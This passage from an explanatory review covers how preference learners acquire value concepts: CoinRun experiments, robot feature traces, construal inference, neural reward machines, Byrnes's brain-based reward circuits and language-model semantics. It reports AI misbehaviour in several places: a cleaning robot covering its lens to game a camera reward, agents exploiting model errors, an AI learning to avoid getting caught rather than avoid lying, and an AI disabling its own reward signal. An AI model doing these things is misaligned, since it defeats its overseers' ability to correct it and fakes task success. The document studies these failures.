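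*CoinRun* describes the procedure, though the algorithm is proprietary. The agent trained as before on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, without being told whether it had earned a reward. It saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level, and ACE used them to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

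A "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards got the coin in 65.42 per cent of 50,000 new levels. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the coin. With that one bit of information, the figure rose to 71.70 per cent. An agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent of levels, so the prudent agent made about three fifths of the same improvement without an answer from a person.

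Unlike the ordinary agent, the agents that used ACE also practised on the new kind of level, so part of their gain may come from practice. But practice doesn't easily explain one recorded run, in which an ACE agent turned round and went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Even the best agent failed on 28 per cent of levels. Without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in those levels, we can't tell whether it lacked the skill or was still pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

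CoinRun is also an easy test of pursuing several candidates at once. An agent can usually get the coin and then run to the right, so it loses little by averaging the candidates. But humans and videos compete for the same budget, and in that case a plain average gave humans nothing.

The videos pose a further difficulty for any method that works on pictures, because a camera pointed at a happy person and one pointed at a good enough screen produce the same image. No collection of unlabelled images will therefore make two classifiers disagree about that case. R1 and R2 differ only for a learner that represents what caused the image. A reader of *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* suggested building such a learner, which would value the hidden states that explain a smile and treat the smile as evidence of them. The reader also suggested that it favour explanations in which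 other agents' mental states predict the reward. The learner would then need a model of how people express emotions, and somebody would have to check that the states in that model matched people's actual mental states.

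## Can a learner acquire the concepts along with the preferences?

A learner can acquire some concepts along with the preferences that depend on them, but it needs more information than judgments of good and bad provide. People can demonstrate a concept to it, let it watch them in varied situations, describe a task, or tell it what they mean. With these methods, engineers don't have to write every feature or label by hand, but they must assume something about how people produce the information. If that assumption is wrong, the learner may acquire the wrong concept.

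### Noticing that a concept is missing

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends only on how high it holds its arm and how fast it works. Its owner pushes the arm sideways, and slightly upwards, to keep it away from some wine glasses. The robot has no feature for fragile things. An ordinary learner treats every push as evidence about the features it already has, so it would conclude that the owner likes the arm held high.

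Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot also estimate how well it could explain a person's input. They measured this with β, which under Boltzmann rationality is how closely people's choices follow their utility. Most learners fix β in advance, but this one infers it along with the feature weights. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every possible weighting, the robot infers a low β, which suggests that the robot lacks a feature.

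For pushes, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. Suppose height is the only feature at stake and only the vertical part of a push affects it. A push of 3 upwards and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 10, and the weakest equivalent, a push of 3 straight up, has 9, so the difference is 1. For a push of 1 upwards and 3 sideways, the difference is 10 − 1 = 9, so β is nine times lower. The second push would be a very inefficient way to change the height, so the owner probably had something else in mind. The robot multiplies its usual change in the weights by the probability that a known feature explains the push, so the weights change very little when that probability is low.

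Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned from every push. Twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people were trying to teach (p = 0.001). In the other tasks, the two robots didn't differ significantly. People also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain will do less damage but still hold the cup at the wrong angle.

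Detecting a missing feature is less reliable when it correlates with a known one. In another test, 12 people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, its confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's movements also happened to avoid a laptop, for which the robot did have a feature, and it became confident that these people cared about the laptop.

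The robot can also have low confidence when it already knows the relevant concept. It knew the cup's distance from the table as a feature, but people trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. Single demonstrations therefore gave unclear results, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature. The method can't distinguish a missing concept from a wrong model of how people act. It also works worst in the most flexible learners, because if a model can represent almost any preference, one of those preferences will usually explain a single push.

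### Teaching the missing concept

A robot that detects it lacks a concept can ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and let a neural network find the relevant feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) instead had the robot ask about the feature directly. In their main example, a person pushes the robot's arm because it is carrying a mug over her laptop. The robot then asks for *feature traces*, movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases. She places the arm above the laptop, moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, and repeats this in other directions and at other heights.

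The learner applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the feature instead of the reward. It trains a neural network so that each position in a trace is likely to score higher than every later one, and so that all starting positions score about the same, as do all final positions. A trace with 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 that pair starts with starts and ends with ends across traces, so a few movements of the arm give the network 7,500 comparisons.

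The traces teach the robot what closeness to the laptop is, but not whether it is good or bad. To learn that, the robot returns to the original push to set the weight on the new feature. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feature traces as purely supplementary feedback.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks. In each, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third, which was distance from the laptop, the table, or a person. The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. It also had the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 positions. The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true one at 10,000 positions the arm could reach, many of them far from the training data.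 Feature traces gave a more accurate reward whatever the amount of data (p < 0.0001). The error fell as the number of traces grew, while the baseline showed no such improvement with more demonstrations.

In a second study, 12 people new to the method each gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. They didn't differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.0964), although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than the baseline's, even though the baseline had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

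These results fit those from Tien and colleagues' scratching task, where tens of thousands of comparisons barely helped but a ready-made "scratched" feature improved performance sharply. A person who wants the arm away from her laptop can convey the concept in ten movements. Demonstrations of the whole task have to convey both the concept and its importance, and they contain few of the bad positions that show where the feature is high.

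But teaching was easier in these experiments than it would be in a home. All 12 people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An owner who has just pushed the robot's arm away may not know what bothered her. The robot also received the positions of its joints and of the objects as numbers, so it didn't have to find the laptop in an image. Even then, the researchers couldn't easily train the network on positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. They had to choose one kind of input for each feature, which required knowing what the feature depended on.

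Dirt would be harder to teach than distance. The cleaning robot's owner could wipe a floor in stages while the robot watches. But the floor would get shinier as it got cleaner, so a network that measured dullness instead of dirt would fit every trace. She could rule that out by using a matt floor, but she would have to notice the problem first. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know what traces to give for a concept as abstract as comfort.

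The effort also grows with the number of concepts. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person teaches each feature separately, then the reward that combines them. At ten traces each, 30 household concepts would take 300 guided movements. Manufacturers could teach shared concepts such as dirt once, for all the robots they sell, so that owners would only have to teach the unusual ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could choose the most informative starting positions itself.

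### A rug that might be wet

A learner that has all the right concepts can still misread someone who applies them differently. Suppose a visitor steps around a dry rug because she thinks it is wet. A robot that assumes she knows the rug is dry will attribute her detour to a dislike of rugs.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, treat this as a problem of *construal*, the simplified way in which a person understands a task while deciding what to do. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function R from someone's path ζ and assumes that she plans with the true rules of the environment, T. Rane and colleagues' learner also infers the rules she has in mind, T̃:

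P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In the rug example, suppose the robot initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the visitor dislikes rugs and an independent 30 per cent chance that she thinks this one is wet. If either is true, she steps around it 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise only 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability each kind of learner assigns to her disliking rugs.

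| What the robot has seen | Assumes she knows the rug is dry | Also infers what she thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| She steps around the rug once | 50% | 23% |
| She does so three times that morning | 99% | 27% |
| She then feels that the rug is dry and walks across it | 90% | 4% |

After one observation, the first learner finds "dislikes rugs" (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) and "doesn't mind them" (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) equally likely. The second learner also considers that she may think this rug is wet. The chance that she doesn't mind rugs, thinks this one is wet and steps around it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243, which makes this the most likely explanation.

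More observations of the same kind make the first learner's error worse, and even seeing her cross the rug barely changes its conclusion. The first learner might put the rug away, whereas the second has reason to tell her that the rug is dry.

Rane and colleagues tested the two kinds of learner on mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the square blocks in the way had notches, slightly lighter squares that walkers could pass through. Some of the simulated walkers used the notches, and others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred the pink goal but hadn't noticed the notches. She could reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so she went to yellow in the other two. The learner that ignored construal inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the learner that inferred her construal got the right answer, pink. When the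 walkers understood notches, the two learners did about equally well.

The researchers then showed 100 people the same paths and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal she preferred.

| Walker | People who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
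| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

People's judgments correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that inferred construal and at 0.757 with those of the learner that didn't. But each correlation covers only four cases, so most of the difference probably comes from the hard case. The instructions also warned people that a goal may seem inaccessible to somebody who isn't paying attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take construal into account when someone points it out, but not how often they do so unprompted.

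How much damage a learner can do by ignoring construal depends on how wrong the person is about the task. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the difference in performance between the two learners:

difference ≤ d · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest gap between what the person expects an action to lead to and what it does lead to, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes. Suppose the visitor thinks that crossing the rug gives her wet feet 80 per cent of the time, when it never does. Then d is 0.8 for wet feet plus 0.8 for dry feet, or 1.6. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 1.6 × 90 = 144. But every policy in such a task is worth between −10 and 10, so the difference can't exceed 20 anyway. The formula gives a tighter limit than this only when d is below about 0.22. For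 larger misunderstandings, it doesn't rule out the worst case or indicate how likely it is.

A more basic limitation is that the method requires the learner to have the relevant concepts already. In the mazes, the researchers had programmed both construals into the learner, which only had to work out which one the walker was using. Similarly, a robot can't infer that the visitor thinks the rug is wet unless it has a concept of wetness and some idea of what people do about it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hard-coded set of construals would clearly not be enough in real settings, which contain countless features.

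If the learner could consider every construal, the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with preferences and mistakes would return. Somebody who avoids rugs all her life might dislike them, or might believe each time that the rug is wet. The hard maze was solvable because the walker could reach the pink goal in one of the three mazes without using notches, and the rug case because the visitor touched the rug. A learner needs some situations in which the person's misunderstanding makes no difference, or some evidence of what she thinks.

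In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The mazes support a slightly different view, because the learner inferred construal and preference together, and evidence about one helped it infer the other. The walker's visit to the pink goal showed what she wanted, so her trips to the yellow goal became evidence that she hadn't noticed the notches.

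### Labels learned from rewards

Reward machines depend on a labelling function that detects events such as "coffee" and "office". Li and colleagues don't require this function to be accurate when the agent acts. Two of their methods label each event separately, and both failed for the robot that dug up pyrite.

Their third method uses the whole history to predict the reward machine's internal state, here whether the robot has any gold. If the robot assigns a cell a 60 per cent chance of yielding gold, a good prediction stays at 60 per cent however often it digs there. Of the three methods Li and colleagues compare, only this one remains consistent when the robot can't observe the full state of its environment. By contrast, naive agents in the experiments in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* tended to exploit errors in their own models, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour.

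Unlike these agents, which start with at least an unreliable detector, the agent in *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) starts with none. It is given the task, for example "get coffee, then go to the office", and receives images and rewards, but it is not told what coffee or an office looks like. A neural network gives each image a probability for every symbol. The reward machine uses these probabilities to predict the reward, so errors in the prediction can be used to correct the network.

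Suppose the network gives one image an 80 per cent chance of showing coffee and a later image a 90 per cent chance of showing the office. The machine is then in the state "has coffee" with probability 0.8, and it completes the task with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training raises both estimates if the reward arrives and lowers them if it doesn't. After many episodes, the network should give the right labels to images that lead to reward when they appear in the right order, even though nobody has labelled any images.

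Umili and colleagues report that agents trained this way outperformed deep reinforcement learning methods that couldn't use the description of the task. But rewards may not determine what the symbols mean, just as judgments of rooms may not determine what "dirty" means. Their example is a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, where the agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Since the order doesn't matter, the network can swap those three labels in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cells don't affect the reward, so the network can give each of them either of the two remaining labels. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 labellings that predict every reward, and only one is correct.

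Tasks in which order matters rule out more labellings. Suppose every step shows coffee, the office or something else, and the agent has to visit the coffee machine before the office. Only one of the 3³ = 27 possible labellings predicts the reward correctly for every sequence. Swapping "coffee" and "office" would predict a reward for going to the office first, and giving either label to anything else would predict rewards that never come. If the agent in the grid also had a task that required the pickaxe, the lava and the door in that order, the 24 labellings would fall to 4. Those four differ only in how they label the gem and the empty cells, which neither task involves.

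Umili and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding the labellings that no amount of data could rule out for a given task. They report that it is about 1,000 times more efficient than the basic methods. An engineer could use it to check a task before training and add another task if the first leaves too many labellings possible.

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) extends the approach to agents that have to carry out many different tasks, using neural reward machines to learn the labels. This should help to separate the symbols if the tasks use them differently. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, do without a labelling function by writing the machine's conditions as formulas over the agent's raw observations. Their methods matched the results of existing reward machines and outperformed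 ordinary reinforcement learning. Such formulas should be easiest to find when the observations are already meaningful numbers, such as coordinates. A formula over pixels that picks out grease on a stove would be much harder to find.

A learner can also, in principle, learn the reward machine and the labels together. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* starts with both unknown, and *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) continues the work on neural reward machines. But a symbol's name then has no connection to anything outside the machine. If the learner swaps "coffee" and "office" in both the labels and the task, all its predictions stay the same. It can still earn rewards, but a person would have to find out which symbol stands for coffee before giving it a new instruction about coffee.

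These methods are hard to use for preferences mainly because they train on true rewards, which a preference learner lacks. If the cleaning robot's owner instead presses a button whenever she thinks it has vacuumed and then mopped, the labels it learns will depend on what she noticed, and she will miss whatever it does while she is out of the room.

### Asking people what they mean

The visitor could have settled the question about the rug by saying "I thought it was wet". LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary but not sufficient for robust value alignment.

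LaCroix's main argument treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party, such as an employer, delegates a task to another. In a standard model, an employer who has the same information as the employee can write a contract that makes the employee act exactly as the employer would, even if their interests conflict. Problems arise when one of them knows something the other doesn't, and this can happen even when their interests agree completely. Suppose one player thinks of a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it. Without communication, they will probably lose. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of transferring information. Complex values require complex information, and he thinks only language is flexible enough to convey it, because speakers can combine words to be as specific as they like.

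LaCroix's other argument compares today's AI with the symbolic programs of earlier decades, which failed partly because programmers had to write a rule for every situation. Machine learning removed the need for most of those rules, but programmers still set the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning seems to avoid this by learning the objective from behaviour, but LaCroix objects that many objectives fit the same behaviour, that people don't act optimally, and that when the stakes are high there may be no time to collect enough examples. Values also change, so a learner can't rely on what it learned in training.

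The economic part of the argument is weaker than it looks. A contract controls an employee only if the employer can reward or punish him, but the owner of a robot with the wrong objective may have no reward or punishment that would influence it. Telling the robot everything she knows wouldn't make it do what she wants. LaCroix grants that the economic model is an idealisation that may not apply to the real world.

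The guessing game shows that the players need some way to communicate, but holding up fingers would be enough. LaCroix accepts that simple communication can align simple values, so the disagreement is about which values count as simple. People taught Bobu and colleagues' robot about distances by moving its arm to give "feature traces", a method that would probably fail for comfort. Even with distances, these people had first watched an instruction video, read a manual and learned in words which feature to teach. The evidence better supports LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment.

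Those instructions were necessary because the robot has to interpret teaching signals too. To learn from a trace, it has to assume that the feature decreases along it. To learn from a push, it has to assume something about how people push, and to learn from a detour around a rug, it has to know which beliefs are plausible. The robot can't learn all of these assumptions from lessons, because each lesson requires assumptions of its own. Engineers therefore program them in, and they are much easier to get right than a full description of what people want. "The feature decreases along this movement" is a narrow claim, and the people in the simulator study could check what the robot had learned by looking at a picture of the feature.

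Language needs interpreting too. A robot that hears "I thought it was wet" has to connect "wet" to water in the rug and understand that "I thought" reports a belief that may be false. Without those connections, it is in the same position as Harnad's learner with her Chinese–Chinese dictionary. But once a robot has grounded individual words, it can combine them. A robot that has learned 50 adjectives and 50 nouns from 100 demonstrations can interpret 2,500 adjective–noun pairs, including many that nobody has demonstrated.

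LaCroix doubted that the language models of 2024 could communicate in the sense his argument requires, but he thought a merely functional understanding of language would be enough for some forms of misalignment. An owner can test that kind of understanding for "wet" by showing the robot a wet rug and a dry one. For "comfortable", she can only compare its answers with her own feelings, which the robot can't observe.

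## Can fixed signals ground preferences, as they may in the brain?

Fixed signals could ground some preferences if a learner can use them to find the matching concepts in its own world model. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is how people come to react to one another's feelings. His account suggests designs for AI, but its most important steps are still hypotheses.

Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out random and learns over a lifetime. A *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genome specifies. The steering subsystem makes pain bad and food good when you're hungry, so it works roughly like a reward function.

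On this view, a person's knowledge of the world is a huge collection of unlabelled patterns. One entry might record that pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with a confidence of 0.184. Yet some of these patterns have to trigger innate reactions. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, who makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid. The remark stings because people have an innate drive to feel liked. But the genome can't have wired your concept of Rita to that drive, because you formed the concept after you met her. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, because learning requires some signal that shows when the connection is right.

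This reverses the usual question. The engineers of the cleaning robot had a number called "cleanliness" and wanted to know what it tracked. In Byrnes's version, the designer knows exactly what the reward circuit does with its inputs, but not which pattern in a future world model will stand for Rita's contempt. Knowing the brain region helps only a little, because learning that Xiu finds you attractive involves the same kinds of data as learning that Fang does, yet you might react to them very differently.

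### From spiders to thoughts of spiders

Byrnes's simplest example is fear of spiders. A circuit in the brainstem, probably in or near the superior colliculus, responds to simple patterns of shape and movement typical of a scuttling spider, and puts the body on alert. The circuit is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

The next component is a *short-term predictor*, a learning algorithm that receives activity from the world model and tries to predict the innate reaction. It adjusts its connections based on the difference between the actual reaction and its prediction. After some experience, it responds to the learned concept of a spider, the word "spider" and the sight of a web. Its output can trigger the innate reaction by itself, so you get nervous when somebody mentions a spider behind you, even though your detector hasn't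 fired.

*Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's guide for AI researchers, explains why the last step matters. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that you know is nearby but can't see. If the sight alone were unpleasant, you would learn to close your eyes. With a predictor between the world model and the reward, believing that the spider is there is also unpleasant, so closing your eyes doesn't help.

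A predictor might also learn to trigger fear of whatever else you were thinking about when you saw a spider. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that attention limits this, because the detector draws your thoughts as well as your eyes to the spider and interrupts any daydream. One reader objected that a spider on an old exercise bike in a basement wouldn't make him afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the predictor probably would learn something about the bike, but too little to notice.

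Suppose the predictor adds up one weight for each active concept, and each prediction error changes those weights by a tenth of the error. A bike, a basement and dim light are in view just before a spider jumps out. If the reaction has a strength of 1 and the predictor predicted 0, each concept's weight rises by 0.1. The same scene then produces a prediction of 0.3, but a bike in a bright gym produces only 0.1. If spiders jump out from bikes in five unrelated places, the weight on bikes rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, while no other concept's weight exceeds 0.1. Repeated encounters with harmless bikes would lower the weight on bikes again. So the predictor, like the agents in CoinRun, needs varied experience to separate things that occur together.

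### How a smile reaches the brainstem

No innate detector can observe another person's feelings directly. Byrnes's solution relies on the fact that people have feelings of the same kinds themselves. In his account, your reaction to a smile from someone called Zoe develops in these steps:

1. Your steering subsystem has an innate signal for your own pleasure. Your world model forms an unlabelled concept of that feeling, as it does for anything that recurs in its inputs.
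2. A predictor learns which concept goes with the signal. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body, because only then does the concept reliably match what you feel. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train to find a concept inside a neural network.
3. Your world model notices that you tend to smile when you feel pleasure, and it associates the two.
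4. Zoe comes in and smiles. Innate detectors for human faces and voices trigger what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which directs your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your concept of pleasure is now free of what you feel yourself, and her smile activates it.
5. The predictor responds to the concept as usual. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the response on as a separate signal, which means, in effect, that somebody else is pleased.

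The predictor must not learn during the last two steps. When you see a man get punched in the stomach, your concept of his pain overlaps with your concept of your own, so the predictor produces a weak urge to cringe. If it kept learning, the urge would gradually disappear, because punches to other people don't hurt you.

The signal that Zoe is pleased isn't yet sympathy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds a circuit that combines how pleased she seems (p), whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy (f), and how much seems to be at stake, which depends on how alert she makes you (a). Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but the simplest formula for it would be

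reward = a · f · p.

When Zoe seems displeased (p = −1) and the stakes are moderate (a = 0.5), the reward is −0.5 if she is a friend (f = 1) and +0.5 if she is an enemy (f = −1). The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite. If she is also your boss, a is higher and you react more strongly either way.

Byrnes thinks this circuit also explains the drive to feel liked. Eye contact triggers the reflex strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The pleasure that the circuit detects then is mostly pleasure *with you*, so that is what you learn to want. He expects people to care more about approval than about how others feel if they react strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a voice across the room. Whether a person learns to want Zoe to be pleased, or to want Zoe to be pleased with them, therefore depends partly on when a crude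 detector responds.

### Evidence and objections

Some of this rests on solid evidence. Experiments on rodents have found small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control hunger, aggression and parenting. Byrnes also cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly towards. He points out that this doesn't require his circuit, because rats might have an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat. Evidence from people is scarcer, partly because the human hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to image.

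The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is disputed. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter of the claim. Opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. If they are right, the genome may build in some concepts, such as "another person in pain", and could connect them directly to reactions. Much of Byrnes's problem would then disappear. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's picture of two subsystems a remarkable synthesis, but its author had been proposing since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, so the praise isn't an independent test of the picture.

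Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the steps that read other people's feelings, and considers the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and oversimplified. He doesn't know where in the brain most of the social components are. One experiment he suggests is to find the innate face detector and trace which cells receive its output, since those that produce the reflex should be among them. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* acknowledges that his hypotheses need much more work, especially data from detailed maps of the brain's connections.

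A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* raised a more basic doubt. If the thought "she's happy" activates the same concept as your own happiness, you could apparently make yourself feel good all day by thinking it. Byrnes replied that you can't simply decide to believe someone is happy when you know she isn't, because the world model learns by predicting sensory input, whether or not the prediction is pleasant. This answers most of the objection. But *wishing* that someone were happy also involves the concept of her happiness, and Byrnes declined to explain in public why he thinks a wish wouldn't have the same effect, so readers can't assess that part of his reply.

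Byrnes uses the drive for approval to explain why people enforce social norms. Another objection, from a reader of *Social drives 2*, is that approval can sustain enforcement but not start it. Punishing a liar earns approval only if others already see it as a sign of honesty. Sympathy for the victims might start the practice where a lie does harm, but people also punish breaches that harm no one.

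### A reward that depends on beliefs

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that nearly all reward functions in AI research depend only on what an agent does or on the state of the world. A reward of this kind that is meant to penalise lying actually penalises getting caught, and a capable agent will learn the difference. A reward that uses predictors attached to the agent's world model could depend on what the agent believes.

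This would help with the cleaning robot that covered its lens in a filthy kitchen because its reward came from the camera image. Suppose engineers use a crude stain detector to train a predictor on the robot's world model, and base the reward on the predictor. In the world model, a cloth over the lens doesn't remove grease, so the predictor still gives the kitchen a score of 2. Covering the lens now yields 1.9 instead of 6.9, while cleaning still yields 5, so the robot cleans. The engineers also don't have to search the world model for the concept of dirt. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* expresses doubt that people could do that by hand for a world model with millions of entries that keep changing.

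However, the stain detector detects nothing when the lens is covered. If the predictor keeps learning from the detector then, it will learn that covered lenses go with clean floors, and the robot will go back to covering the lens. Training has to pause whenever the detector can't see, so the engineers need another fixed signal to trigger the pause. The robot might also avoid bad news by never entering the kitchen. People do something similar when they stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. Byrnes agrees that this happens, and thinks the real puzzle is why it doesn't happen every time.

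Stopping the training permanently creates a different problem, because the predictor then keeps any mistakes it learned from the detector. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates this. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object, normally its mother. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then stops learning for good. Goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes. On Byrnes's account, if the detector responds to a boot during those hours, the gosling stays attached to that particular boot.

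Further learning can correct such mistakes. In Byrnes's sketch of a child's fear of strangers, an innate circuit makes the child afraid of any unfamiliar adult. After the stranger has played with her for a while, her predictors learn to expect fun and the circuit stops producing fear. But it is hard to decide how much learning to allow. *Reward Function Design* describes the same dilemma for an AI's desires in general. If training continues for too long, the desires fit the reward so closely that the AI exploits errors in the reward. If training stops early, its desires depend on what it happened to experience first, and it faces Armstrong's problem of concept extrapolation. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

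The concepts may also change after a predictor has stopped learning. A reader worried that this would matter most for an AI that learns quickly and keeps revising its world model. Byrnes thinks human concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood, since adults can still understand memories from decades ago. If concepts did drift, he doubts there would be a direct fix, because no independent signal would show how they had changed. A predictor could treat its own confident answers as correct, for example by rounding anything above 95 per cent up to 100, but it might then gradually learn noise.

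Engineers would also have to choose the signals. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, innate circuits can respond to another person's feelings but not directly to what she sees or thinks, because they have no variable for, say, a saxophone. By the same reasoning, a robot would need a counterpart of pain to detect its owner's pain with this method. Copying all the human signals would give the robot spite and a craving for approval. Engineers could remove the "enemy" setting, so that f is never negative, but nobody knows whether the rest would make a machine reliably kind.

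Even well-chosen signals may not last once the learner can think about them. People avoid addictive drugs that their innate reward would favour, and some who are addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to match what they have learned to want. They are usually right to do so, but an engineer has reason to worry about an AI with the same ability. If the AI learned to value finishing its work above everything else, it might treat its distress at other people's suffering as an addiction and switch it off.

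## Do large language models already have grounded value concepts?

Large language models probably contain some value concepts that track the world. These concepts are less certain to match people's in unusual cases, and a model can have a concept without acting on it. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train it on people's preferences between its answers. If this training produces a usable concept of harm or honesty, a preference learner could start from that concept. The owner of a cleaning robot could then tell the robot in words what she means by "clean".

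### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. In Bender and Koller's view, meaning requires a link between words and things. The octopus has never connected the signal for "stick" with a stick, so it has learned only the form of the language.

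They also predicted that the octopus would be exposed if a bear attacked one of the castaways and she asked how to fend it off with some sticks, because the octopus wouldn't know what to say. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, replies that the octopus would only need more text. He adds two castaways who are experts at fending off bears and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give good advice without ever seeing a stick. Most people couldn't give good advice about fending off a bear either, but we don't conclude that they don't understand the word "stick".

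The success of later models supports Gubelmann's view of what the octopus could say, but not of whether its words would mean anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch, and grant that the messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. Harnad's machines used symbols, whereas language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors aren't arbitrary, but each is still related only to other vectors.

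Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that models are generally too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to guess, and good guesses depend on relations such as the one between buying a car and buying a vehicle. He suspects that most people who call models "all syntax" would accept, if pressed, that they have *inferential* meaning, which consists of relations among expressions. If so, the dispute is about *referential* meaning, which relates expressions to the world.

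### Matching one arrangement to another

Inferential meaning may be enough for some words. Someone who knows which inferences "and" allows knows nearly everything about it, and many other meaningful terms have no obvious referent. But a robot that has to avoid cruelty needs more. It could infer that torture is cruel and that cruelty is worse than rudeness, but still fail to notice that somebody in front of it is in pain.

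Søgaard thinks models already go beyond inferential meaning, because words in a model are arranged similarly to things outside it. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages without any translated examples. They have also found simple mappings from language models to image models and to recordings of brain activity. The dictionaries only connect words with words, so the match with images is better evidence. But even an image is a representation of the world, and Søgaard claims only *weak* referential meaning on this basis.

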